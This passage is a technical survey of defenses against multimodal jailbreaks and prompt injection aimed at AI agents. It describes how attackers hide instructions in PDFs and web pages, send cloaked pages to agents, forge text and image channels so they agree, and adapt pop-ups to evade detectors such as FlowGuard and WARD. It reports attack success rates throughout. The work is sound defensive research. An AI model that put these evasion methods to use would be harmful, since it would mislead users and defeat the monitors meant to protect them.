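MirrorCheck was also tested against an adaptive attacker who knew the whole system. To make its choices harder to predict, it picked its image encoders at random and added a little noise to them. With seven or more encoders, it was right over 98% of the time, but this test used only ten pairs of images and target captions. The adaptive attack was also probably weak. It should have been harder to detect than an attack that ignored the defense, yet MirrorCheck was right only 91% to 92% of the time against a comparable attack of that kind on the same captioning model.

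In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) treat the opposite, too much similarity between image and text, as the warning sign. An attacker can optimize an image to make a model answer a particular harmful request. This tends to bring the model's representation of the image closer to that of the request, even though a person would see no connection between the two.

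Similarity alone did not separate the attacks from clean images, because it varied too much from one request to another. The detector, CIDER, instead measures how similarity changes when it removes fine noise from the image:

drop = similarity(text, original image) − similarity(text, denoised image)

The defense runs 350 denoising steps on the image and measures the drop in similarity after every 50. If any drop exceeds a threshold, the model refuses to answer. A clean photo should keep about the same similarity throughout, while an optimized image loses the pattern that the attacker added, so its similarity should fall.

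CIDER detected about 80% of altered images and reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 60% to zero. It also reduced performance on normal tasks by about 30%. Xu and colleagues had set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, but they calibrated it on harmful requests paired with ordinary photos, which evidently differ from everyday tasks. They attribute the loss to refusing flagged inputs outright. When they let the model answer from the denoised image instead, normal performance hardly changed, but the defense became much weaker.

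Both detectors target images that a model misreads. They offer little protection against a seller who uploads an ordinary photo of a better kettle than the one for sale. The caption would accurately describe the photo, the regenerated picture would match it, and there would be no hidden pattern to remove.

### Comparing the model's own predictions

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowGuard, which needs no captions or generated pictures. It runs the protected model three times: with the user's text alone, with the image and a fixed neutral prompt asking for a description, and with the text and image together. Each time, it records only the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

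*P*ₜ, *P*ᵥ and *P*ₘ denote the distributions for text, the image and both together. FlowGuard compares them using three standard measures. Entropy, *H*(*P*), is the uncertainty in a distribution, and is zero when one token is certain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), is large when *P* gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under *Q*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

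FlowGuard's four features are

visual influence: *U*ᵥ = *D*(*P*ₘ ‖ *P*ₜ)

text influence: *U*ₜ = *D*(*P*ₘ ‖ *P*ᵥ)

agreement: *R* = 1 − JSD(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ᵥ)

reduction in uncertainty: *S* = [*H*(*P*ₜ) + *H*(*P*ᵥ)] / 2 − *H*(*P*ₘ)

Yeon and colleagues call the first two "uniqueness", the third "redundancy" and the last "synergy". *U*ᵥ is high when the image greatly changes the model's prediction, because the prediction from text alone is then a poor guide to the final one. *S* is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with one, and negative when it is less certain.

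These can diverge. For example, suppose the first token can only be "blue" or "red". The table gives the probability of "blue" in each run and the resulting features, in bits.

| Case | Text only | Image only | Both | *R* | *S* | *U*ᵥ | *U*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image settles an open question | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| The channels agree, but the combination unsettles the model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
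| The channels disagree, and the model follows the text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.88 |

A check based only on agreement would flag the last case and pass the middle one, while one based only on *S* would do the reverse.

FlowGuard uses only harmless data to learn what normal values look like. Yeon and colleagues calculated the four features for 10,000 ordinary questions about images and trained a separate isolation forest on them for each protected model. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random points until each example stands alone. Unusual examples need fewer splits, so the detector flags inputs that it can isolate in few splits. Training on about 2,000 examples gave nearly the same accuracy.

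Training FlowGuard without attacks made it better at catching new ones. The researchers compared it with a neural network trained on the same four features plus examples of attacks from one benchmark. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.98 on the benchmark it had trained on but fell to 0.61 and 0.56 on two others. FlowGuard's AUC was 0.92 on the first benchmark and 0.88 and 0.89 on the others. This is good evidence that learning normal behavior helps with unfamiliar attacks.

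### Attack success, false alarms and speed

The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for attacks from one benchmark. Llama Guard 4 classifies the content of a request as safe or unsafe, but has no specific test for conflict between text and images.

| Attack | No defense | CIDER | MirrorCheck | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long fake dialogue in the text | 58.4% | 53.9% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
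| Instruction written inside the image | 84.0% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Optimized pixel changes | 51.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Image and text optimized together | 96.0% | 21.8% | 23.6% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Harmful words encoded as color cues | 94.8% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 20.2% | 9.1% |

FlowGuard was best when the harmful meaning depended on both text and image. The content classifier was better against text-only attacks and, on this benchmark, against instructions written in the image. In these attacks the harmful words are all in one channel, so comparing channels adds less.

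The results were similar for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, where no attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. Attack success averaged 7.9% for a version of LLaMA-3.1-70B with an added vision encoder and 10.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the researchers had only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and approximated the rest. A developer can use FlowGuard without access to the model's weights, but not if the provider returns only text.

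FlowGuard's false alarm rate was 2.4%, and it took about 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 4.5 seconds for MirrorCheck and 8.5 for CIDER in the same tests. It also reduced accuracy less on poor photos. On questions about blurred and badly framed pictures taken by blind people, the model's accuracy was 56% without protection, 54% with FlowGuard, 38% with MirrorCheck and 35% with CIDER.

The false alarm rate depends on the cut-off. The strictest setting that Yeon and colleagues tried reduced average attack success to 7.8% but flagged 9.8% of harmless inputs, while the most lenient flagged only 0.1% but let 14.8% of attacks succeed. The default let 8.2% of attacks succeed and flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. A setting stricter than the default did worse on both measures, at 9.5% and 5.2%. A stricter cut-off on the same scores can't let more attacks through, so some of these figures may be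 off by a point or two.

None of these tests involved an agent operating a website. An agent may begin its output with the same formatting whatever is on the page, so the first token may reveal little. FlowGuard can also examine later tokens. Examining three tokens instead of one caught 2.1% of the attacks that had evaded it, but tripled the time to 3.9 seconds.

### Attackers who know about FlowGuard

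Yeon and colleagues tested two stronger attacks. In the first, the attacker knew the detector and could calculate how each change to the input would affect the protected model. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer and to keep the four features close to their average for harmless inputs. The researchers varied the weight on the second goal. In the table, attack success is how often the model would give a harmful answer if the detector did not block it.

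| Weight on looking harmless | Attack success | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.52 |

The attacks had almost stopped working by the time they looked harmless. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack cannot be both stealthy and successful.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At a weight of 1, 42% of the attacks worked, and an attack still looked less suspicious than a random harmless input about 22% of the time. The researchers don't report how many attacks both worked and escaped detection. They tried no weights between 1 and 10, where an attacker might find a useful compromise. Their attacker also aimed for the average harmless input, although an attack only needs to fall just inside the detector's cut-off.

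In the second test, the text and image both steered the model toward the same answer. For 200 harmful requests, the researchers separately optimized an addition to the text and a change to the image to make the model begin its reply with the same compliant words, then combined them. These attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defense and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard. Average *S* was −0.31 under attack and +0.42 for comparable harmless inputs.

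FlowGuard compares the two channels' whole probability distributions for the first token, so forging agreement on the most likely token was not enough to evade detection. The channels' probabilities for the other tokens still differed. But the attacker in this test did not try to match those probabilities or keep *S* positive, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who both coordinates the channels and adapts to the detector.

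### Agreement was a poor warning sign

Yeon and colleagues also tested each feature as a detector on its own. The reduction in uncertainty, *S*, had an AUC above 0.88 on all three attack benchmarks. Agreement between text and image, *R*, had an AUC of only about 0.32 on one of them, which is worse than chance (0.5). On that benchmark, an attack looked less suspicious than a harmless input in about two out of three comparisons based on agreement alone.

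That benchmark contains requests whose text and image are each harmless but become harmful together, such as a question about what to cook beside a photo of household chemicals. The text and photo complement each other, as they do in an honest question about a photo, and make no incompatible claims. Many harmless inputs also have low agreement, because the model can predict little about the answer to a question like "What is this?" without the image.

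Researchers use "inconsistency" to mean several things. Wu and colleagues look for two conflicting descriptions of an image. CIDER tests for a similarity that disappears after denoising. FlowGuard's best feature measures whether combining the inputs makes the model less certain, which can happen even when the inputs agree. FlowGuard's results support monitoring that change in certainty, but they are not direct evidence that contradictory text and images indicate an attack.

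A rise in uncertainty also doesn't show that anyone intended harm. Under the weighting rule that Barua and colleagues fitted, evidence of 5 favoring one color and −5 favoring another cancels out when the two sources are weighted equally. A model that gives one color a probability above 99% from either source alone then gives the two colors equal probability when it has both sources. *S* is then about −0.94, far lower than the average under attack in the test with coordinated channels. It would be the same whether a seller uploaded the wrong photo by mistake or lied.

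*S* can also miss a false description if a model gives much more weight to text than to images. The model may then follow the text confidently despite a clear photo, as in the last row of the blue-and-red example. *S* stays positive there, but the low agreement and the text's unusually large influence reveal the conflict. This is a good reason to use all four features, although Yeon and colleagues did not test this on false product descriptions.

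### Consistency checks that do not compare

Some defenses are called consistency checks but don't measure consistency. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) describes a "cross-modal consistency check" as the last stage of a defense against jailbreaks. Earlier stages pick out the parts of the image that attract the most and least attention from a model, separate the foreground from the background, and extract any writing. GPT-4o describes the resulting pictures. The final stage puts these descriptions, the extracted writing and the user's request into one prompt, which asks the protected model to refuse if the request could lead to a harmful answer.

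DefenSee's prompt does not ask the model to check whether the image and the text match, and the system calculates no score for their agreement. It works because it turns the image into text, which lets the model apply its safety training, which was mainly on text. On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee reduced attack success from 46–49% to less than 2%, but it also rejected 12% of harmless requests, and 14% on a second model. These results support converting images to text before a safety check. They are not evidence for an alarm on disagreement, because DefenSee is not designed to flag a mismatch such as a photo of a red kettle beside a description of a blue one.

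*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures mismatch, but as only one of three signals, alongside harmful concepts and suspicious formatting, such as a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. Like FlowGuard, SelfGuard trains without real attacks. It uses imitations made from harmless image-text pairs. To imitate a mismatch, it swaps in the text from another pair, replaces the name of an important object, or covers part of the image. A classifier learns to distinguish these mismatched pairs from the originals, and its output becomes part of the overall score.

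SelfGuard uses three signals because mismatch alone will not catch every jailbreak. Its training also treats mismatch as a sign of harm. SelfGuard learns to score a harmless question paired with the wrong photo as an attack, so a shop page that shows the wrong photo by mistake would also raise the score.

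## Comparing two versions of the same page or document

Unlike a photo and its caption, the rendered image of a page and its underlying text come from the same file and should mostly contain the same words. A sentence that software can extract but a reader cannot see may have an innocent explanation, but it is still a stronger sign of a problem than a photo that doesn't quite fit its caption.

Such mismatches are possible because software draws a page and extracts its text by separate routes. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain how this works in a PDF. The file stores a code for each character. A viewer uses the code to find a shape in the font, while a text extractor typically uses it to find a letter in a separate table. The table lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard doesn't require its letters to match the shapes,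 so a file can display one word while the extractor returns another. A file can also contain text that readers can't see, for example because it is the same color as the background or lies outside the page.

Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, exploited this gap against online services years before language models read documents. Liu and Ming identified 25 versions of the gap and tested them on seven commercial AI services. On each service, 12 to 21 of them led the model to repeat false content that was not visible on the page. When they removed the mismatch but kept the visible text and the question, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

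### Reading the page twice

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) looks for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It extracts the text in blocks, such as paragraphs, and compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as a request for a positive review. If part of a block is close in meaning to one of them, the tool renders the smallest region of the page containing that block as an image. It then runs optical character recognition on the image and lists the extracted words that are missing from the result. If the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase, it flags the document.

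The compared region has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. For example, a paper about prompt injection might contain an instruction quoted openly in one paragraph and a hidden copy in another. Comparing whole pages would miss the hidden copy because the same words appear in the visible quotation.

For example, suppose the agent shopping for a kettle opens the warranty, which is a PDF.

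| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Rendered page, read by OCR | The warranty covers the heating element for one year. Keep your receipt. |
| Extracted text | The warranty covers the heating element for one year. The warranty covers accidental damage for life. Keep your receipt. |

Aligning the two versions in order matches the first and last sentences and leaves the whole middle sentence unmatched. PhantomLint uses a coarser method that ignores word order. It would find only "accidental damage" and "life" missing, because the visible text contains the other words. Those missing words would be enough to reveal the middle sentence, but the method would miss a hidden "not" if the same block also displayed one.

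PhantomLint would probably never compare the words, because the hidden sentence is a false claim and doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases. A developer could run OCR on every block instead, but this would take longer and cause more false alarms. If OCR misreads one word in a thousand, a 6,000-word document will produce about six mismatches even if nothing is hidden in it.

### PhantomLint's results

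Murray created 26 documents that hid prompts in various ways, and PhantomLint caught all of them. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and academic preprints, and none of six documents whose prompts were visible. This is good evidence that the OCR step works however the text is hidden. It is weaker evidence about prompts with unfamiliar wording, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases similar to those on the tool's list.

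To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three (0.092%), all false alarms. OCR had misread non-English letters in two papers and very small print in the third. This low rate depends on the phrase filter as well as the OCR test. The organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before Murray downloaded the papers, or the tool may have missed them.

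PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. That is acceptable for screening conference submissions, but too slow for an agent that opens a dozen pages for one purchase. Liu and Ming's scanner takes less than 0.3 seconds per PDF, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same machine. It searches the file for structures that can make the two versions differ, instead of rendering the page. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a similar approach for web pages that checks the browser's computed style for each piece of text, including its opacity and font size.

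The shortcuts detect only the hiding methods that their developers anticipated, and they can flag files whose two versions match. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers because their fonts lacked a proper table of letters. The researchers inspected 30 of these cases and found them all harmless. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a full comparison, not to block files.

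### CrackedPDFs

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a much larger benchmark of 29,322 one-page PDFs, 9,774 of which contain hidden instructions. They started from 4,983 synthetic documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets. The harmless files include matched controls made from the same documents as the injected files, so that a detector can't succeed just by spotting traces of the software that produced the PDFs.

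The researchers tested detectors that examine the extracted text, the file's structure, or both. They did not test OCR comparison as a detector. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a classifier for prompt injections | Extracted text | 0.39 |
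| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.50 |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | Structure | 0.65 |
| Hybrid | Text and structure | 0.96 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Extracted text | 1.00 |

PromptGuard caught only 25% of the injected files. Extraction had discarded the evidence that a person couldn't see the instructions, so PromptGuard had only their wording to go on. The word-frequency classifier's perfect score is misleading because the software that generated the attacks had put fixed marker words around each one, and the classifier had learned to rely on such words. The hybrid detector worked from text without these markers.

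The hybrid detector caught 971 of the 973 injected files in the test set and flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4%. Its accuracy on the injected files and their matched harmless controls was 95.9%, which implies that nearly all of the false alarms were on the controls. The false alarm rate was therefore about 8% on the controls and close to zero on the other harmless files, so a test without the controls would have shown almost no errors.

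It also performed poorly on some hiding methods left out of its training. It scored the injected file as more suspicious than its control in only 42% of pairs when the message was hidden as an acrostic, which is worse than guessing. An OCR comparison doesn't need examples of each hiding method. Thienpreecha and Subramanian used rendering and OCR to confirm that their injections were hidden, so a comparison should expose most of them. They did not measure how many false alarms it would cause on the controls.

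### The same words with a different meaning

A check for missing words can't detect words in the wrong order. In some of Liu and Ming's PDFs, all the text is visible, but the file stores it out of reading order. The extracted text then contains exactly the right words but can pair a question with the wrong answer.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in Office documents. One slide displays "Contractor indemnifies Client", but common extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who has to pay. In another file, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000, but Excel displays it as $1,000 because the cell's number format shows amounts in thousands. The spreadsheet misled seven of eight chat assistants and coding agents in at least nine out of ten trials.

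Extraction can also omit text. Li's example is a manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Many extractors skip footers, so the model never receives the limit. PhantomLint would not detect this omission because it checks only for extracted words that are missing from the image. Also checking for words in the image that are missing from the extracted text would catch it, but would flag every web banner with words in its picture.

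Some agents already inspect files themselves and find places where the displayed and stored content differ. Google's Antigravity reported in one trial that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. It was misled in 22% of all trials, compared with 82% for OpenAI's Codex, which relied on standard text extraction.

Li's defense, Prism, determines what Office would display by applying the file format's rules for visibility and number formats. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Positioned text, such as text on slides, must be rendered, which takes about 12 seconds. When Prism checked an existing extractor's output, it flagged five of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those contained real mismatches, such as text outside the slide. To keep false alarms low, this mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss a reversed clause if each part is on its own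 line.

### Innocent mismatches

Much invisible text has a legitimate purpose. A web page may contain closed menus, labels for screen readers and metadata for search engines. Li found hidden text in 7% of a sample of ordinary Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. On the live websites that Zhang, Chen and colleagues crawled, most mismatches between the screenshot and the structural view came from hidden labels or tooltips.

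An OCR comparison can at least clear one common kind of invisible text. OneOffTech, a software company, points out that scanned documents often have a transparent layer of text over the page image to make them searchable. A rule against transparent text would flag all of these files, but an OCR comparison would pass them as long as the layer matches the scan.

OCR is another source of error, and an attacker can exploit it. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that small changes to the image of a word could make Tesseract, the OCR program that PhantomLint uses, read the word as its antonym. If the extracted text also contained the antonym, the comparison would find no mismatch, although a person would read the original word. OCR can also read text too faint for people to notice. To reduce this problem, PhantomLint blurs low-contrast regions before reading them.

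Two captures of a page can also differ simply because the page changed between them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that a simple comparison of two visits by the same browser flagged 7.2% of popular sites, almost as many as a comparison between a browser and an AI agent. The paper's method loads each page several times as an ordinary browser and counts only differences larger than the page's normal variation. This reduced false alarms to 0.9% of sites and still caught 97% of the differences that the researchers had planted in test pages. It took about a minute per page in their setup, so it suits occasional audits better than use while an agent is shopping.

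### Attacks that leave no mismatch

A site can recognize an agent by the name it declares and send it a different page from the one its user would get. The agent's screenshot and extracted text will then match, because both come from the altered page. Detecting the substitution requires visiting the page again under a browser's name and comparing the two versions.

When Chen and colleagues visited popular sites while identifying themselves as ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of the sites refused access and 5% sent altered content. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI agents, and text written only for agents was rare. In the clearest case, a news publisher sent AI visitors a page containing sponsored copy from a bank that ordinary browsers did not receive.

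Plainly visible instructions also create no mismatch between the image and the text, because they appear in both. *Mind the Web* (2025) reports that instructions in comments and product reviews can work on agents that read the page's code, its screenshot or both. Surveys of web injections therefore have to record visibility separately. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) does this by loading each page in a browser.

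### A mismatch does not reveal intent

Comparing the two versions can show that a model would receive text that a person would not see, but not who put the text there or why. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that, in July 2025, 18 preprints contained hidden instructions to manipulate AI-assisted reviews. The organizers of ICML 2026 used the same technique to catch reviewers who broke the rules. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), they added a hidden instruction to every submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They detected 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use such models.

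A check on one of those PDFs could correctly find a hidden instruction that the paper's authors did not write, even if the instruction is plainly meant to manipulate a model. Its purpose might be clear from the wording, but not from the mismatch alone.

An agent can protect its user from hidden text without determining the intent behind it. It can ignore text that the page does not display, or it can read only the rendered image, which Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) recommend for security-sensitive PDFs. But an agent that ignores all hidden text on a web page also loses the labels that identify icon-only buttons.

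## The objection that attackers can make the channels agree

Comparing two versions of a page exposes hidden text, but an instruction in plain view appears in both versions, and the attacker only has to write it once.

Agreement between channels is good evidence only if the channels tend to fail independently. On a web page, one author often creates everything the channels carry.

### Why a shared author matters

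Suppose an attacker prepares a set of pages, and each of two channels fools the agent on 40% of them. If the failures are independent, both channels fool the agent on only 16% of the pages (0.4 × 0.4), so an agent that acts only when both channels support the action cuts the attacker's success rate by more than half. If the same person wrote the content of both channels, the failures can fall on the same pages, and the share can be as high as 40%, in which case the second channel gives no protection.

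In general, both channels fool the agent with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that a given channel fools it and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With *p* at 0.4, a correlation of 0.5 gives 28%.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, apply the same reasoning to an agent with several verifiers, programs that each check a claim in one channel. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance that all of them approve a false claim is at most the product of their error rates. They call this bound optimistic when an attacker controls both the DOM and the screenshot. They assume only that the errors of each pair of verifiers are independent, which is enough for two verifiers. With three or more, the errors must be independent as a group.

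Attackers who can make the channels agree greatly change what an agent should conclude from agreement. Suppose 1% of pages contain a false price, and the channels agree on 95% of honest pages. If false prices came from independent errors that happened to match 1% of the time, a page whose channels agree would have about a 0.01% chance of being false. If they came from attackers who always make the channels match, the chance would be 1.05%. This is slightly above the original 1% because the only pages whose channels disagree are honest ones with mistakes.

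An agent can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to stop without treating agreement as a reason to go ahead.

### Counting one lie twice

Fusion can make a coordinated lie more persuasive. Barua and colleagues fitted a rule to vision-language models in which evidence from text and image adds up in log-odds. Suppose both weights equal 1 and the prior log-odds are zero. If a seller's false description contributes 2, the model gives odds of about 7 to 1 (88%) that the kettle is blue. If the seller also uploads a false photo that contributes 2, the total is 4 and the odds rise to about 55 to 1 (98%).

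That would be correct if the description and the photo were independent evidence. But if the seller would always forge a photo to match a false description, the photo adds no information, and the odds should stay at 7 to 1.

The weighting rule from perception research also assumes independent errors. A developer could measure the correlation between channels on ordinary pages and correct for it, but an attacker controls that correlation on a forged page.

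### Forging every channel

An attacker's most direct way past a consistency check is to forge every channel so that they all agree. The attacker can also target the component that compares the channels, put the harm where no channel contradicts another, or use content that looks ordinary.

*MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from using both channels. The benchmark runs agents in an Android emulator, where they receive a screenshot and a text description of the screen's structure. It pairs each of nine everyday jobs, such as sending an email or adding a contact, with each of 12 attacker goals, for 108 tasks. The attacker can plant content in messages, web pages and other material that the agent encounters, but can't change the user's request, the model or the operating system. After every action, the benchmark checks from the phone's state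 whether the agent has reached the user's goal or the attacker's.

Across nine models, attacks succeeded in an average of 51% of tasks with one agent framework and 50% with another. With the first framework, the rate ranged from 24% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83% for GLM-4.5V.

An instruction that appears in two channels also appears twice, so repetition might explain any benefit. To test this, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same instruction in different ways on four of the nine jobs.

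| How the agent received the instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Once in the text | 68.8% |
| Twice in the text | 72.9% |
| Twice in the image | 27.8% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

A second copy in the text added only 4 points, while a copy in the image added almost 17, so repetition alone explains little of the gain. But using two channels also gives the attacker two chances. If the text worked in 68.8% of tasks and the image in 27.8%, independently of each other, at least one would work in 77%. The measured rate is higher, which fits the researchers' view that the channels reinforce each other.

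The sample was probably small. If each of the four jobs was paired with all 12 goals, there were 48 tasks per condition, and the difference between putting two copies in the text and putting one in each channel is only six tasks. The tasks reuse the same jobs and goals, so they are not statistically independent, as *MobileInject* acknowledges.

In a comparison covering all 108 tasks, the aligned injection succeeded on 30 where neither the text nor the image succeeded alone. From the agents' recorded steps, the researchers conclude that the image ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text makes it easy to interpret and act on. Some of the 30 may be due to chance, because agents can behave differently from run to run. Counting the tasks where the text or image alone succeeded but the aligned injection failed would help to show how many.

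Another benchmark found no clear effect from adding an image. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site, first with only the accessibility tree and then with a screenshot as well. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs without the screenshot and 11 of 105 with it. A test this small could miss an increase of several percentage points, but the result doesn't support the idea that a second channel always makes an attack much stronger.

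The objection holds even if the two channels don't reinforce each other. A text message on a phone normally appears in both the screenshot and the structural view, so the single-channel injections in *MobileInject* are the artificial ones. If a check catches text-only and image-only injections, the attacker can still use the aligned version, which takes no extra effort and worked at least as well.

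Wang, Li and colleagues tested only defenses that change the agent's prompt. The most effective one lowered attack success on GLM-4.5V from 83% to 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recommend developing stronger defenses, including checks for consistency between channels, but such checks would not detect the aligned injections in their own study.

An earlier attack, CrossInject, also used text and image together. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction in a document or web page and made small changes to an image so that models would associate it with the same instruction. They also added optimized text to the user's command. In one test on an agent that writes recipes, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Success fell to 69% without the image changes and to 50% without the added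 text. An earlier method that changed only the image, which they tested for comparison, never succeeded. But the CrossInject attacker could alter the user's command, which someone who controls only a web page can't do.

### Attacking the component that compares

A component that compares channels has to read them, so the page can influence it too. An attacker can defeat the check by altering an image to fool both the agent and the checking model, which is why Wu, Shah and colleagues could only bound attack success at 38%. Attackers can manipulate reliability estimates in a similar way.

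Attackers can also plant text aimed at the checker itself. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that reads the user's task, the screenshot and the HTML and decides whether the page contains an injection. They observed that existing guards could follow planted instructions, such as a request to ignore suspicious content, so they trained WARD on 10,500 examples of attacks that targeted both the agent and the guard, along with as many harmless examples. A program that only compares strings can't follow instructions, but it may depend on character recognition, which an attacker can mislead in other ways.

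WARD's training data include injections in the HTML, in the screenshot and in both, and it learns to recognize malicious content wherever it appears. Because this kind of detector doesn't depend on disagreement between the channels, it can catch an aligned injection that a consistency check would miss, provided that the content looks malicious.

### Harm that no channel contradicts

Some attacks create no detectable conflict between the channels, even though the attacker has done nothing to make them agree. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark of such attacks. Each page displays an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the user's session has expired, with one button. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. Clicking the button requests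 a file or opens a page that asks for a login or a permission.

The screenshot and the code don't conflict here. Both may label the button "Continue", and only the code contains its destination. A check that flagged every link whose destination is missing from the screenshot would flag nearly every link on the web.

The benchmark has 180 pages for each of two agents, both running the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One agent receives only a screenshot. The other, a browser agent, also receives a list of the page's interactive elements. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types into the login form or grants the permission before a defense raises an alarm.

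The researchers first used fixed pop-ups. They then gave the attacker a description of each defense and let a language model revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The user's task and the button's destination stayed the same. The table shows attack success before and after this adaptation for some defenses.

| Defense | What it examines | Browser agent | Screenshot-only agent |
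|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pop-ups only) | Nothing | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD, larger version | Task, screenshot and page code | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| Text classifier | Page text | 89.3% → 94.3% | Not applicable |
| DeAction | Task, screenshot, history and proposed action | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| Safety examples in the agent's prompt | No separate detector | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

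Adapted attacks succeeded on average 91.99% of the time across 11 defenses for the browser agent and 91.87% across ten for the screenshot-only agent. Most of the defenses had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. Adaptation raised the success rate substantially against SnapGuard with both agents, and against DeAction and the safety examples with the screenshot-only agent.

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of the image's visual complexity, so its early success had little to do with recognizing the attack, and the attacker could change how the page looked. DeAction, which checks whether a proposed action fits the user's task, remained the most effective with the browser agent, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-agent runs on harmless pages.

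The ordinary appearance of the pop-ups matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested the defenses on VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the harmful task openly. On those pages, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced completed attacks on the browser agent from 35% to zero. AdaptiveVPI's fixed pop-ups succeeded 87% of the time against an agent protected by the larger version of WARD.

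The adapted pages also worked on other models. The researchers took pages that had fooled Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and tried them unchanged on two other models, keeping the same defenses. On Gemma-4-12B, the average success rate was 84% against browser agents and 92% against screenshot-only agents. On Muse-Glimmer-30B, it was 95% and 84%. These rates are higher than they would be for all pages, because the researchers selected pages that had already worked. Even so, an attacker could prepare pages against one model and use them on another. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may be harder to fool.

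### What AdaptiveVPI tests

None of the defenses in AdaptiveVPI checks whether the screenshot and the page code agree. Most detectors examine a single channel. WARD can read both, but it classifies their content without testing for agreement. DeAction compares a proposed action with the user's task, and the prompt-based defenses rely on the agent to detect attacks. The attacks' high success rates are therefore evidence against these defenses, and only indirectly against consistency checks.

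A consistency check would probably have done little better. The browser agent could read the pop-up's message only in the screenshot, so a check that looked for it in the list of elements would have found it missing. But the list contains only interactive elements, so the check would have found ordinary paragraphs missing too.

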